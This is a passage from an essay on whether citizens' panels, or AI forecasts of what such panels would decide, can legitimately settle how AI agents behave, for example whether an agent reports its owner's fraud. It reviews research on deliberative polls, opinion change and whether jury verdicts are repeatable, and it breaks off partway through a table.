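People who will never agree on whether an AI agent should inform on its user might still agree on how to decide. Lazar and Manuali call this benefit of democracy "conciliation". If everyone can understand and watch the procedure, those who lose have a clear reason to accept the result.

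Germann, Marien and Muradova's *Scaling Up?* (2022) tested whether mini-publics make people more willing to accept decisions they disagree with. Each of the 1,309 participants in Ireland stated a policy preference and then read about an invented decision that went against it, made either by elected politicians or by referendum. In some versions, a mini-public had considered the issue first, and the final decision either followed or overturned its recommendation. Participants thought the process fairer, and were more willing to accept losing, when a mini-public had taken part. This effect was largely limited to cases where the mini-public had also recommended against their preference and the final decision followed that recommendation. When a recommendation was overturned, it made no difference whether politicians or voters had done so. The effect came mainly from people with little trust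 in politics, who are presumably the hardest to win over.

This is good evidence about what makes people accept a decision, but it can't show that they should accept it. Lafont makes the same point about survey research on mini-publics, arguing that citizens' perceptions of legitimacy cannot settle whether a process is legitimate.

A fair process can also produce an unjust verdict. Suppose a panel votes 57 to 43 that AI tutors should refuse to teach the children of an unpopular sect. Even if the draw was fair, the briefing was balanced and everyone had a chance to speak, a company that complied would be doing wrong. The usual reply is to limit what a panel may decide. Lafont holds that majority support alone cannot make a decision about fundamental rights legitimate, and that people must be able to contest such decisions on their merits, for instance in court. Lazar and Manuali likewise recommend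 combining majority voting with constitutional protection for basic rights and persistent minorities.

Those limits have to come from outside the panel, and people disagree about them too. The tutoring case is easy because almost any list of rights would cover it. Whether a business owner has a right not to have his own software inform on him is much closer to the question the Canadian panel is supposed to answer. If the company declares this a right beforehand, it has made the panel's decision itself.

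Panels also leave out some of those their decisions affect. The cheated supplier may be in Mexico, but the draw covers only adults living in Canada. The waste from Shin-Kori will outlast everyone who voted on the reactors, and a panel on AI-run farms could not include the chickens. Democratic theorists disagree about whether everyone subject to a rule should have a say in it, or everyone affected by it. Lafont defends the "subject to" principle and argues that democracy can extend beyond the state without adopting the "affected by" principle.

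An organiser can fix part of this by drawing the panel from several countries, which would give a Mexican supplier a chance of being chosen. The organiser can also invite witnesses to speak for animals and future people, but both would still depend on the sympathy of those who vote. An accurate forecast of the verdict would reproduce any lack of sympathy among the voters.

### Which conditions count as good?

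All of these arguments assume that someone can specify good conditions for deliberation. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, casts doubt on this for a single person. He examines the theory that what is valuable for you is whatever you would value after an ideal process of reflection, and asks which process counts as ideal. One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it, and she might call the book brainwashing before reading it even though she would call it an insight afterwards.

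Giving her more information does not obviously settle the matter, because the order in which she learns things may affect what she concludes. She could ask which process she would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular, and Carlsmith notes that a great many processes would produce people who approve of the process that shaped them.

A group faces the same difficulty. To find out what Canadians would think on reflection, organisers could reasonably run a weekend panel that hears from accountants and prosecutors, or a month-long panel that hears from whistleblowers. If the first favours reporting and the second opposes it, there may be no fact about which verdict is Canada's true considered opinion. Organisers can run panels more than once to find out how often this happens, but this won't show which design to trust.

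Carlsmith discusses several replies, including that different processes might converge, or might agree on enough for practical purposes. If almost every sensible panel would reject silence, answer (d), the company has learned something, even if the panels split over whether to warn the owner first. He also distinguishes looking for a process whose output would *define* what is valuable from looking for one that is merely better than relying on one's present judgement. A mini-public only has to be the second kind. He thinks people can ultimately choose to treat different processes as authoritative to different degrees. If so, the choice of witnesses, briefing and length needs a moral defence as well as a technical one, because whoever makes it is partly choosing the answer.

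### What a forecast leaves out

Now suppose that the panel never meets, and the company has only the predictor's 84 percent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar problem in *The Original Position*, his 1973 review of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had defended two principles by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or convictions. Dworkin objected that nobody had in fact agreed to anything, and that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

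He illustrated this with a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One player suggests throwing the hand in, but another refuses because she is about to win. The first replies that she would have accepted this rule if he had raised it before the game. That may be true, but she never agreed to it. By appealing to her hypothetical consent, he is only pointing out that the rule is fair and sensible, and he could have argued that directly.

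Telling the Canadian owner that "a panel would have voted to report you" is an equally weak justification, because the number 84 contains no reasons. If the panel would have had good reasons, the company can give him those, and he can try to answer them.

Dworkin's point applies to real panels too. The owner was almost certainly not among the 400, so he wouldn't have agreed to anything even if the panel had met. On Fishkin's account, the vote matters because it estimates what the owner and everyone else would think after deliberating. A forecast estimates the same thing, and if it is accurate enough, the company loses little by using it.

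Much the same is true if the purpose of a panel is to find the right answer. Suppose that a panel picks the right one of two answers with probability r, and that the forecast matches the panel with probability a, whether or not the panel is right. The forecast is then right with probability

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r).

With r = 0.7 and a = 0.9, this is 0.66, only four points worse than the panel itself.

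Replacing deliberation with a forecast weakens the procedural argument most, because a process that never took place cannot have treated anyone fairly. Jürgen Habermas, who holds that law gets its legitimacy from the democratic procedure that makes it, also complained that Rawls relied on hypothetical deliberations, according to Boston Review.

Lazar and Manuali explain in more detail what is lost. They used six democratic values to judge projects in which language models summarise public comments, find widely supported statements, lead discussions or vote in place of individual citizens. Three of the values are goods in themselves: citizens' equal standing, their control over those who act on their behalf, and the chance to take part in political life. The other three are conciliation, the change in people's views when they engage with one another, and better decisions.

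Their discussion of models that vote for people is the most relevant here because they ask what would be wrong with a proxy even if it worked well. Citizens who delegate politics to software do not develop civic virtue. A proxy trained on an initial survey also treats its owner's opinions as fixed. Developers could correct this by consulting her repeatedly, but she would still miss the experience of changing her mind after meeting an opponent. Losers cannot inspect a model's reasoning the way they can follow a majority vote, so they have less reason to accept the result. The decisions may also get worse, since real opponents bring out hidden information and real politicians sometimes invent policies that no one has yet thought of wanting.

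Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, though the models could improve public discussion elsewhere. They add that values such as equality and authorisation matter much more for the use of state power than for how a chatbot converses. The fraud case falls in between, since an agent's report could lead the police to investigate the owner.

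Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, finds a similar loss in Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's short statements and software identifies those with broad support. A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one experiment because it saw no substantive connection between the statements labelled as consensus. Connor, an anthropologist, studied the developers' plans to add language models to the platform. She argues that consensus found in this way draws its authority from probability and computation rather than from "the people", and warns of "illusions of consensus". A company would create such an illusion if it presented a forecast as the public's actual verdict.

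These objections all concern models whose output replaces a decision or passes for one. People can also treat a forecast purely as evidence of what a panel would decide, just as they treat an exit poll as evidence of an election result. Parties write speeches based on exit polls, so the polls have to be accurate. They need no authority of their own, because nobody takes office until officials have counted the votes.

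The comparison with election forecasts is helpful only up to a point, because votes are always counted after an election, whereas most forecast panels will never meet. If a company changes its product to match thousands of untested forecasts, it makes little difference to users that the company regards them only as evidence, so whether a forecast needs authority depends on what someone does with it and who can stop them.

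### Four uses, from least to most authority

| Use of the forecast | In the fraud example | Where the authority comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions for real panels | The forecast is close to 50 percent, so the organisers convene a panel | The organisers' existing power to set the agenda |
| Preparing a real deliberation | A simulated debate turns up an argument about false accusations that the booklet omits | The real panel, which still decides |
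| Setting a revocable default | The agent warns the owner first, until a panel has met | An accountable body that adopts the default and can withdraw it |
| Making a final decision | The forecast fixes the agent's behaviour and no panel reviews it | The forecast itself |

Choosing the wrong question wastes a weekend of deliberation or delays a panel. Organisers might pick questions where the forecast is close, or where the predicted verdict differs most from what AI systems do now. A minority that loses every opinion poll, the kind of group Lafont has in mind, could also use a forecast to ask for a panel, on the ground that deliberation would probably change the result. Organisers still have some power, because a question they leave off the list gets no verdict. They can limit this power by choosing some questions at random, which auditing requires anyway, and by accepting petitions for others.

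An essay in the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy* proposes using simulated deliberation to prepare for human deliberation, as a "deliberation-making" tool rather than a "decision-making" one. Trainee facilitators could practise on simulated participants who react to what they say. In an epidemic, a health official could generate a simulated debate in minutes and use it to gather comments from affected communities within 72 hours. Organisers who could not recruit people with a certain view could have a model supply it, but the essay restricts mixed panels of humans and models to low-stakes topics and warns against using such panels to avoid recruiting marginalised people. It calls the complete replacement of human deliberation an anti-democratic shortcut, a phrase borrowed from Lafont.

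The limit is hard to keep to, even within the essay, which also suggests that local governments short of money might use simulations instead of advisory mini-publics. Organisers can also spoil an audit if they use the predictor's simulated debates to help write the booklet, because this may steer the panel towards the predicted verdict. A match between the panel's verdict and the prediction is then weaker evidence that the predictor is accurate.

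A revocable default is harder to judge, because the agent still has to do something about the invoices between panels. Dworkin describes a case where hypothetical consent does count. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion. This helps justify the transfusion even if the man later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor for it. He lost nothing by not being consulted, because he would have said yes at the time. Dworkin contrasts this with an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday and discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

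A forecast-based default resembles the transfusion when a decision cannot wait. It becomes more like the sale of the painting if the company keeps enforcing it after people have learned something important, such as that agents often mistake honest errors for fraud. Giving the default an expiry date would help, but the public, unlike the patient, can still speak for itself. Many Canadians may object today to a rule that they would accept after a weekend of study, and by enforcing it the company would override the opinion they actually have.

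Being able to revoke the default is not enough to answer this. Lafont observes that citizens who authorise a dictator to decide everything do not live in a democracy just because they can withdraw their permission later. Somebody answerable to the public should therefore adopt the default openly, state that it rests on a forecast, and hear complaints from the people it affects. A panel must also have a real chance of replacing it.

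Even then, the company can reverse a rule more easily than its effects. It can stop its agents from reporting owners, but it cannot undo an arrest. If the forecast gives similar support to (a), an immediate report, and (b), a warning first, this favours (b), although a dishonest owner could destroy the records after being warned.

None of the arguments for listening to panels supports giving a forecast the final say. If a verdict matters as an estimate of public opinion or of the right answer, there is no good reason to stop people from checking it. If it matters because the process was fair, a forecast lacks that justification because it didn't come from that process. Real panels seldom have the final say either. Voters had the last word on British Columbia's electoral system, and theorists still dispute whether any mini-public should make binding decisions. Vrydagh (2020), in *Democracy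 without Shortcuts*, summarizes a debate in which ten scholars responded to Lafont on this and related issues. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, counts Lafont's case against binding powers among the more persuasive criticisms of mini-publics.

A company could nevertheless end up treating the forecast as the final decision without ever choosing to. This would happen if, to save money, it kept postponing the panel that was supposed to review a forecast-based default, year after year.

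## How far does deliberation move opinion, and why?

The simplest *baseline forecast* for a deliberative poll is that the first survey's result will not change. That forecast would have worked well for the split between the two camps at Shin-Kori. Whether a predictor is worth building and checking depends on how often and how far deliberation changes the overall result in other polls.

### America in One Room

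In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. This was the first event in America in One Room, a series of national deliberative polls. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the participants with a control group of 844 people who answered the same questions at about the same times but had no briefing or organised discussion. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

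The published averages cover the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. Ignoring direction, the average shift on these was about 0.7 points for Democrats and 1.1 for Republicans, while the control group hardly moved. On a few proposals, support within one party changed by about 40 percentage points. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 23 to 62 percent, while their support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government savings fund for every newborn, fell from 62 to 21 percent.

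Even here, the baseline would have been fairly good at picking sides. Of the 52 party averages (two parties on 26 proposals), 43 finished on the same side of the midpoint as they started. Eight of the nine that crossed were Republican. Giving every average an 83 percent chance of staying on its side would have earned a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5, although that rate was known only afterwards. The baseline would have been much worse at predicting levels of support. On the trade agreement, the Republican average rose by only 1.9 points out of 10, but the share in favour rose by 39 percentage points.

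These proposals are not a typical sample. A party that starts far from the midpoint is less likely to cross it, so the baseline would probably pick the wrong side more often on questions where the parties start closer to the midpoint. The averages also leave out independents, so they don't show how far participants as a whole moved. But Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, so their shifts often reinforced each other.

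Later editions covered climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants, and democratic reform in 2022, with 582. Hewitt and colleagues pooled 65 proposals from all three polls and from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points across all 65 proposals, compared with about 0.9 on the 26 divisive proposals from 2019. Part of the difference is that 34 of the 65 proposals were about chatbots, on which the parties probably disagreed less to begin with.

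Fishkin and colleagues report that some, but not all, of the 2019 changes faded after the weekend. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that participants and controls still differed in voting intention at a follow-up about a year later. A forecast of "deliberated opinion" therefore needs dates for both the panel and the final survey.

### When the total stands still

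The net change can be small even when many people change their minds. Suppose five members of the Canadian panel rate the statement "An AI agent should report its owner's fraud" from 0 to 10, before and after the weekend. The table shows two possible results.

| Member | Before | After, if everyone moderates | After, if people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
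| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Eva | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Every column has an average of 5, with two people in favour, two against and one in the middle, so the baseline forecast would be perfect both times. But in the last column Ana has gone from opponent to supporter, Eva has lost her conviction and Chloe has turned against the idea.

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling *opinion mixing*. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares every pair of people before and after:

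τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Five people make ten pairs. If everyone moderates, all ten pairs keep their order and τ is 1. τ is also 1 if everyone moves up by the same amount, or the same fraction of the way towards the average. If people change places, Ana overtakes Ben, Chloe and Eva, and Dev overtakes Eva. Four pairs reverse and six keep their order, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. A lower τ means that more pairs have reversed.

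Goyal and colleagues applied the measure to two online deliberative polls that Meta held with Stanford. The Meta Community Forum of 2022, on safety in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants from 32 countries and a control group of 6,101. The 2023 forum on generative AI had 1,529 participants from four countries and 1,094 controls. The control groups answered both surveys but saw no briefing material.

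| | Questions | Median τ, participants | Median τ, controls | Questions with more mixing among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 69 |
| 2023 | 44 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 41 |

Deliberation increased mixing on nearly every question, but not by much. A τ of 0.248 means that about 38 percent of pairs swapped order between the surveys. About 35 percent did among the 2022 controls, who only filled in the same questionnaire twice. Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as genuine reconsideration, which is plausible, but most of the mixing would have happened without deliberation, because some people reconsider on their own and others probably forget their earlier answers.

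Some of the softening of extreme views would also appear in a repeated survey without deliberation, because someone who starts at the top of the scale can only move down. In America in One Room, the Democrats and Republicans who began at opposite ends of the scale moved closer together on all 26 divisive proposals, and participants converged more than controls. In the Meta forums, high answers tended to fall and low ones to rise, but only slightly more among participants than among controls.

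Deliberation made the spread of opinion less predictable. In 2022, disagreement, measured by the variance of the answers, grew on 28 of the 71 questions and shrank on the other 43. In the control group it grew on only two questions, by less than 1 percent each time. A forecaster who assumed that discussion always reduces disagreement would have been wrong on about two in five questions. In the 2023 forum, variance grew on only 4 of 44 questions.

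All these measures leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. The share of such answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among participants in 2022. That group is small, but at Shin-Kori most of the people whose answers changed had started out undecided, and forecasting the final vote requires predicting how undecided participants will vote.

Much of this individual movement cancels out in the total, so it doesn't affect predictions of the total. But it is a serious problem for simulations that imitate particular citizens, as in Leike's proposal. If real people's answers shift this much between two surveys with no deliberation in between, even an excellent imitation will often get an individual's final answer wrong.

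### Reading, listening and talking

A forecaster wants to know which part of a deliberative poll changes minds, because the briefing booklet is available in advance but the discussion isn't.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into a deliberative poll held around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property taxes from new businesses. Everyone received briefing material on both issues before the weekend. On Saturday morning, eight randomly chosen groups discussed tax sharing while the other eight discussed the airport. Everyone then answered questions on both issues before the groups swapped topics. When they answered, the two halves had done the same reading and differed only in what they had discussed on site.

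Discussion accounted for nearly all of the change in opinion on tax sharing. The scale ran from −1, for keeping all the revenue local, to 1, for sharing it by voluntary agreement or with state incentives. The half of the sample that had just discussed the issue had moved by 0.31 since the first interview, while the half that had only read about it had moved by −0.01. When the second half then discussed the issue, it moved by 0.32. The whole sample went from −0.12 to 0.24, so the baseline forecast would have been on the wrong side.

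The airport results were different. Support for expanding the airport rather than closing it to passenger flights fell by 0.17 on a similar scale among those who had discussed it, and by 0.09 among those who hadn't yet. The difference between the halves could have been due to chance, and opinion in both halves changed little afterwards. Most of the change seems to have come before the weekend, from the booklet or from conversations at home. Fishkin and colleagues cite the New Haven study as evidence that information alone changes few opinions, but that claim fits the tax result better than the airport result.

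Discussion also made people's rankings more orderly. Participants ranked four options on taxes, running from full local control to compulsory sharing. At first, 52 percent of participants had rankings that fitted a single line, on which people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. By the end, 80 percent did. If everyone's ranking fits the same line, some option beats or ties with every other in a head-to-head vote. Otherwise, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the winner depends on the order of voting. A forecast of which option a panel will choose should therefore be more reliable after discussion than before it.

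The experiment could not separate the effects of the small groups from those of the expert sessions, because each half-day contained both. It also covered only two issues. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) reports on 348 participants from across the European Union in EuroPolis, a deliberative poll held near Brussels in 2009, and 729 controls. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' support for fighting climate change at the expense of growth was 5.87 at recruitment, 6.29 on arrival and 6.65 at the end. More than half of the rise came before the participants met. The small movement towards resuming construction at Shin-Kori also came before the final weekend.

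By August, two months after the event, support for climate action had fallen back to 6.32, a net gain of 0.45. The controls, who did not attend, gained 0.24 over the same period. After adjusting for people's starting opinions and backgrounds, Sanders attributes a gain of 0.37 points to the event. Participants also became more favourable to the EU, which was not one of the two discussion topics.

Sanders then tried to find out why opinions had changed. He reweighted the participants to resemble the controls, in case people willing to give up a weekend are unusually open to persuasion, but this made little difference. He also tested whether people changed more if they had learned more, had been in better discussions, had started further from their group's average, or had found the experts, politicians, documents or other participants helpful. Of 72 possible effects, four were statistically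 significant, which is about what chance alone would produce. He concluded that none of these explanations accounted for the changes, but his measures were rough. He had to rely on participants' ratings of discussion quality because researchers had coded the conversations of only seven of the 25 groups.

Goyal and colleagues had better records from Shaping Our Future, a 2021 online poll run with 38 American colleges and universities. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements from 116 small groups on a three-step scale from opposed to supportive. When one group's statements on a proposal were on average one step more supportive than another's, support among the first group's members rose by about 1.6 points more out of 10. Among members who said nothing on the topic, the difference was still about 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples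 or anecdotes, but new arguments had no detectable advantage over familiar ones.

This doesn't prove that the discussion changed people's minds, because someone convinced by the booklet would both speak in favour of the proposal and rate it higher afterwards. The results for silent members make it less likely that the booklet fully explains the finding, but those members had read it too. The finding also helps little with forecasting, because a predictor has no transcript before the panel meets and would first have to guess what people will say.

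### Do small groups go to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in 2002 that discussion among like-minded people tends to make them more extreme. As Fishkin and colleagues summarise his argument, members of a group that mostly leans one way will mostly hear arguments for that side, and they also compare themselves with one another and feel pressure to keep up. For example, ten Canadians who mildly favour reporting fraud might persuade one another that agents should call the police at once. If this happened regularly, a forecaster could predict the shift from the first survey alone by assuming that every group would move further in the direction it already leaned.

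Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested whether small groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 21 deliberative polls from Europe, the United States, Australia and China. They compared each group's average opinion on each issue before and after deliberation, and it moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45 percent of 2,601 cases. The typical movement was slightly away from that extreme, by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

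Group averages moved towards the initial views of men, of better-educated people and of richer people slightly less than half the time, so groups did not tend to move towards their more privileged members' views. Opinions within groups became more alike in about 60 percent of cases, but the effect was tiny.

This is strong evidence against a general rule of polarisation, but plenty of groups did become more extreme. The test for domination also can't detect a forceful speaker of any background who persuades the rest of the group. The results come from a format that works against Sunstein's two causes of polarisation, because organisers assign people to groups at random, brief them on both sides and collect their final answers in private. Social pressure may matter more in citizens' juries, which usually try to agree on an answer, and in assemblies, which vote on joint recommendations, so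 a predictor trained on deliberative polls could misjudge both.

### What a forecaster could have seen coming

Farrar and colleagues attribute the contrast between their two issues to how much people had already heard about each. In the year before the New Haven poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. Opinion has also changed more on less prominent issues in other deliberative polls, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. A forecaster can count newspaper articles before a panel meets, so press coverage is a usable clue to how far opinion will move.

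Immigration does not fit this theory well, because it was among the most covered issues in America in 2019, yet Republican opinion on it moved a long way. Farrar and colleagues had expected that people who had debated an issue badly would be too entrenched for a weekend of deliberation to change their views. Fishkin and colleagues think partisans often hold firm views because they have never seriously considered the other side's arguments, so they are easier to move once they do. If so, the amount of coverage matters less than whether people have heard both sides, which is much harder to measure from outside.

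The direction in which opinion moves is harder to predict than whether it moves. Opposing parties don't always meet in the middle. On the 26 divisive proposals, Republicans moved towards the Democrats' starting position 20 times, but Democrats moved towards the Republicans' only 11 times. On immigration, Democrats mostly became more liberal while Republicans moved towards them.

The briefing material should help predict which way opinion will move, since it contains the main arguments people will hear. Democrats became less supportive of baby bonds and a $15 minimum wage after discussing the national debt and regional differences in living costs. Expensive proposals don't always lose support, though. Republicans became more supportive of extending health-insurance subsidies to more of the middle class, which also costs money. Explanations for such shifts are easy to find afterwards, so a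 fair test would require someone to write down the expected direction beforehand.

The best sign that the direction of opinion change is partly predictable comes from an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues. They measured the opinions of 4,088 Americans before and after conversations with AI chatbots, which lasted about ten minutes on average. Most participants discussed proposals from the pool of 65, while a control group chatted about travel. The proposals that gained support after people discussed them tended to be the ones that had gained support in the original deliberative polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. The experiment measured changes in people's opinions, not forecasts by the AI systems, but it suggests that some of a panel's movement comes from arguments available before it meets. The chats were a worse guide to changes in disagreement, because they slightly widened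 the spread of opinion, whereas the deliberative polls had narrowed it.

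## Would a second body reach the same verdict?

A forecaster who knew exactly how a weekend of deliberation would change Canadian opinion could still get the panel's verdict wrong, because the verdict also depends on which 400 people the organisers happen to draw. The verdict's *repeatability* is how often a second panel, convened in the same way with different members, would agree with the first. Repeatability limits how reliable any forecast can be, since one forecast cannot match two panels that disagree.

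### The luck of the draw

Suppose that 60 percent of a population would support a measure after deliberating on it. An organiser draws 17 people at random for a citizens' jury, and the measure passes if at least nine of them vote for it. Leaving aside any influence the jurors have on one another, the chance that exactly k of them vote for it is

C(17, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of 17. There are 19,448 ways to choose ten, so the chance of exactly ten votes is 19,448 × 0.6¹⁰ × 0.4⁷, or about 19 percent. Adding up the chances for every number from 9 to 17 gives 80 percent. The jury rejects the measure the other 20 percent of the time, even though most of the population would support it.

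A perfect predictor, with complete information about the population but none about who would be on the jury, would give the measure a 0.8 probability of passing. If it had to answer yes or no, it would be right 80 percent of the time. The probability that two such juries agree, by both passing or both rejecting the measure, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. One jury's verdict therefore predicts the next jury's less accurately than the perfect predictor does.

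The table repeats the calculation for other panels. Each cell gives the percentage chance that a panel sides with the majority of the population, followed by the percentage chance that two panels agree.

| Support in the population after deliberation | 17 people | 101 people | 501 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 percent | 57 / 51 | 66 / 55 | 81 / 70 |
| 55 percent | 66 / 55 | 84 / 74 | 99 / 98 |
| 60 percent | 80 / 68 | 98 / 96 | over 99.9 / over 99.9 |
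| 70 percent | 96 / 92 | over 99.9 / over 99.9 | over 99.9 / over 99.9 |

With about 500 people, the risk of a different verdict is close to zero at 60 percent support but still large when opinion is nearly even. Random selection also limits how accurately percentages can be forecast. At 60 percent support, it gives the share in favour a standard deviation of 12 points in a jury of 17 and about 2 points in a panel of 500.

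The Brier score also has a lower limit. If a panel says yes with probability r, even a predictor that knows r has an expected score of r(1 − r). The chance that two panels disagree is 2r(1 − r), which is twice that. The same holds for averages over many questions, so the best achievable Brier score is half the rate at which pairs of panels disagree. For the jury of 17, it is 0.16. A predictor could do better only by learning about the people on the panel, for example from their recruitment surveys.

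Quotas reduce the effect of chance on a jury's verdict only modestly. If 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women would support the measure, a jury with the right balance of men and women would reject it almost as often as one drawn without quotas, because most of the disagreement is within each sex. Balancing the jury by initial opinion, as the Shin-Kori committee did, works better. If the population starts evenly split, and 90 percent of initial supporters and 30 percent of everyone else end up in favour, it lowers the risk of rejection from 20 percent to about 15.

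More complicated decisions need larger panels. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, calculated how many randomly chosen people are needed to divide a budget in a way that also suits the population they come from. Ignoring a slowly growing factor, the number is proportional to m/ε², where m is the number of projects and ε is the loss the organisers will tolerate. Doubling the number of projects about doubles the panel size, and halving the tolerated loss about quadruples it. The size of the population makes no difference. These results assume that the panel finds a division that suits its own members, which a real panel may not do.

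### When members influence one another

Jurors talk before they vote, so their 17 votes are not independent. Suppose that half of all juries include someone who makes an excellent case for the measure, and that each member of those juries has a 70 percent chance of supporting it. In the other juries, each member has a 50 percent chance. Average support is still 60 percent, but the measure now passes only 73 percent of the time, and two juries agree 61 percent of the time. As with a misleading booklet, adding members would hardly help. If the same speech could sway everyone on a panel of 501, the measure would still pass only 75 percent of the time.

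Deliberative polls have some protection against this because participants talk in small groups. If each of fifty groups of ten has its own chance of including an excellent speaker, the effects mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the final share rises only from 2.2 points to 2.6. Small groups don't protect against the influence of a brilliant expert who addresses the whole panel.

Discussion could also make juries more consistent, perhaps by correcting careless first impressions. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested this by reconvening the same online juries on similar cases. They changed the names jurors saw for one another, so the jurors didn't realise they had met before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, although earlier research had led the researchers to expect that chance early remarks would lead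 the same jury to different decisions. According to a summary by JD Supra, a legal news site, the experiment had 1,403 participants in 259 online trials, and groups matched their earlier decision about 63 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent when the researchers combined the opinions of people who had not deliberated together.

This is reassuring about discussion, but the experiment kept the same people and changed the case, so it doesn't show whether different people would reach the same verdict on the same case. Hu and colleagues also attribute part of the consistency to group polarisation, in which discussion strengthens a jury's initial majority. That is a warning for forecasters, because a jury that begins at 9 to 8 and ends at 15 to 2 looks decisive, yet one different juror at the start might have produced 15 to 2 the other way.

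### The same programme twice

The most direct test is to run a jury twice with the same question and witnesses but different jurors. Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, using two three-day juries of 17 people from Greater Manchester. The jurors had to decide whether a National Health Service (NHS) body could combine patients' records, with names removed, for research and planning, and who should be able to use them. The organisers matched both juries to the English population in sex, age, ethnicity and education, and to a national survey of views on privacy. Both heard five witnesses, including one who argued for wider use of the records and one for more patient control.

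At the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the records for research. The table gives most of the individual votes.

| Question | Jury 1 | Jury 2 |
|---|---|---|
| May the NHS body create the records? | 17–0 yes | 13–4 yes |
| Should patients have a choice, or should the body only publish its plans? | 9–8 for a choice | 12–5 for a choice |
| If patients have a choice, should they have to opt out or opt in? | 16–1 opt out | 12–5 opt out |
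| Access for university researchers? | 15–2 yes | 14–3 yes |
| Access for a drug company looking into a genetic disease? | 12–5 yes | 10–7 yes |
| Access for an insurer setting premiums? | 14–3 no | 16–1 no |
| Access for council staff planning care homes? | **10–7 yes** | **11–6 no** |
| Access for a private firm comparing deaths after surgery? | **10–7 yes** | **11–6 no** |

The juries also agreed by large margins to give access to two groups of NHS staff, so they reached the same majority on eight of ten votes. Both reversals were on close questions, and chance in the selection of jurors could easily explain them. Two juries of 17 drawn at random from an evenly divided population differ by four votes or more almost a quarter of the time.

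The jurors' first questionnaires show that the reversals came about differently. Support for giving the private firm access rose by five votes in both juries, from five to ten in the first and from one to six in the second. On care homes, the first jury began with four supporters and gained six. The second began with six and ended with six, because three members changed their minds in each direction. Someone who knew the jurors' initial opinions might have predicted the first reversal, but would have had no reason to expect the second.

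*Commercial use of health data* (Tully, Hassan and colleagues, 2019) describes another pair of juries, in Manchester and York, with 18 jurors each. Over four days, the jurors judged eight uses of anonymous patient data, and the most common answer for each use was the same in both cities. Fifteen jurors in each city accepted a software company's plan to train a system to diagnose sepsis, and none in either city accepted a health club's plan to identify members at risk of a heart attack.

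The margins differed much more on a plan to help family doctors find frail elderly patients who need extra care. The number of jurors who accepted it fell from 16 to 9 in Manchester but only from 14 to 13 in York. One Manchester juror wondered whether the plan was pointless when the NHS already had too little money. Manchester still leaned towards the plan, with nine jurors in favour, six against and three unsure. But a forecast that "more than half will accept it" would have been wrong in Manchester and right in York.

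The two pairs of juries can be compared on 18 questions by whether more than half of each jury was in favour, counting "unsure" as not in favour. The paired juries agreed on 15. On 13 questions, at least 70 percent of the first jury was on one side, and the second jury always took the same side. It did so on only two of the five closer questions. The second jury predicts the first nearly as well. At least 70 percent of the second jury was on one side on 15 questions, and the first jury agreed on all of them except the frailty plan. The best Brier score a predictor could have expected is about 0.083, which is half the disagreement rate of three in 18. This estimate is rough because the same few jurors answered all the questions in each pair.

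Two juries on AI differed more. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) asked 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the systems less accurate. The jurors could choose among three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully, B was as accurate as an expert and explained them partially, and C was more accurate than an expert but explained nothing. After hearing witnesses and talking in small groups, the jurors voted on each of four scenarios.

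| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
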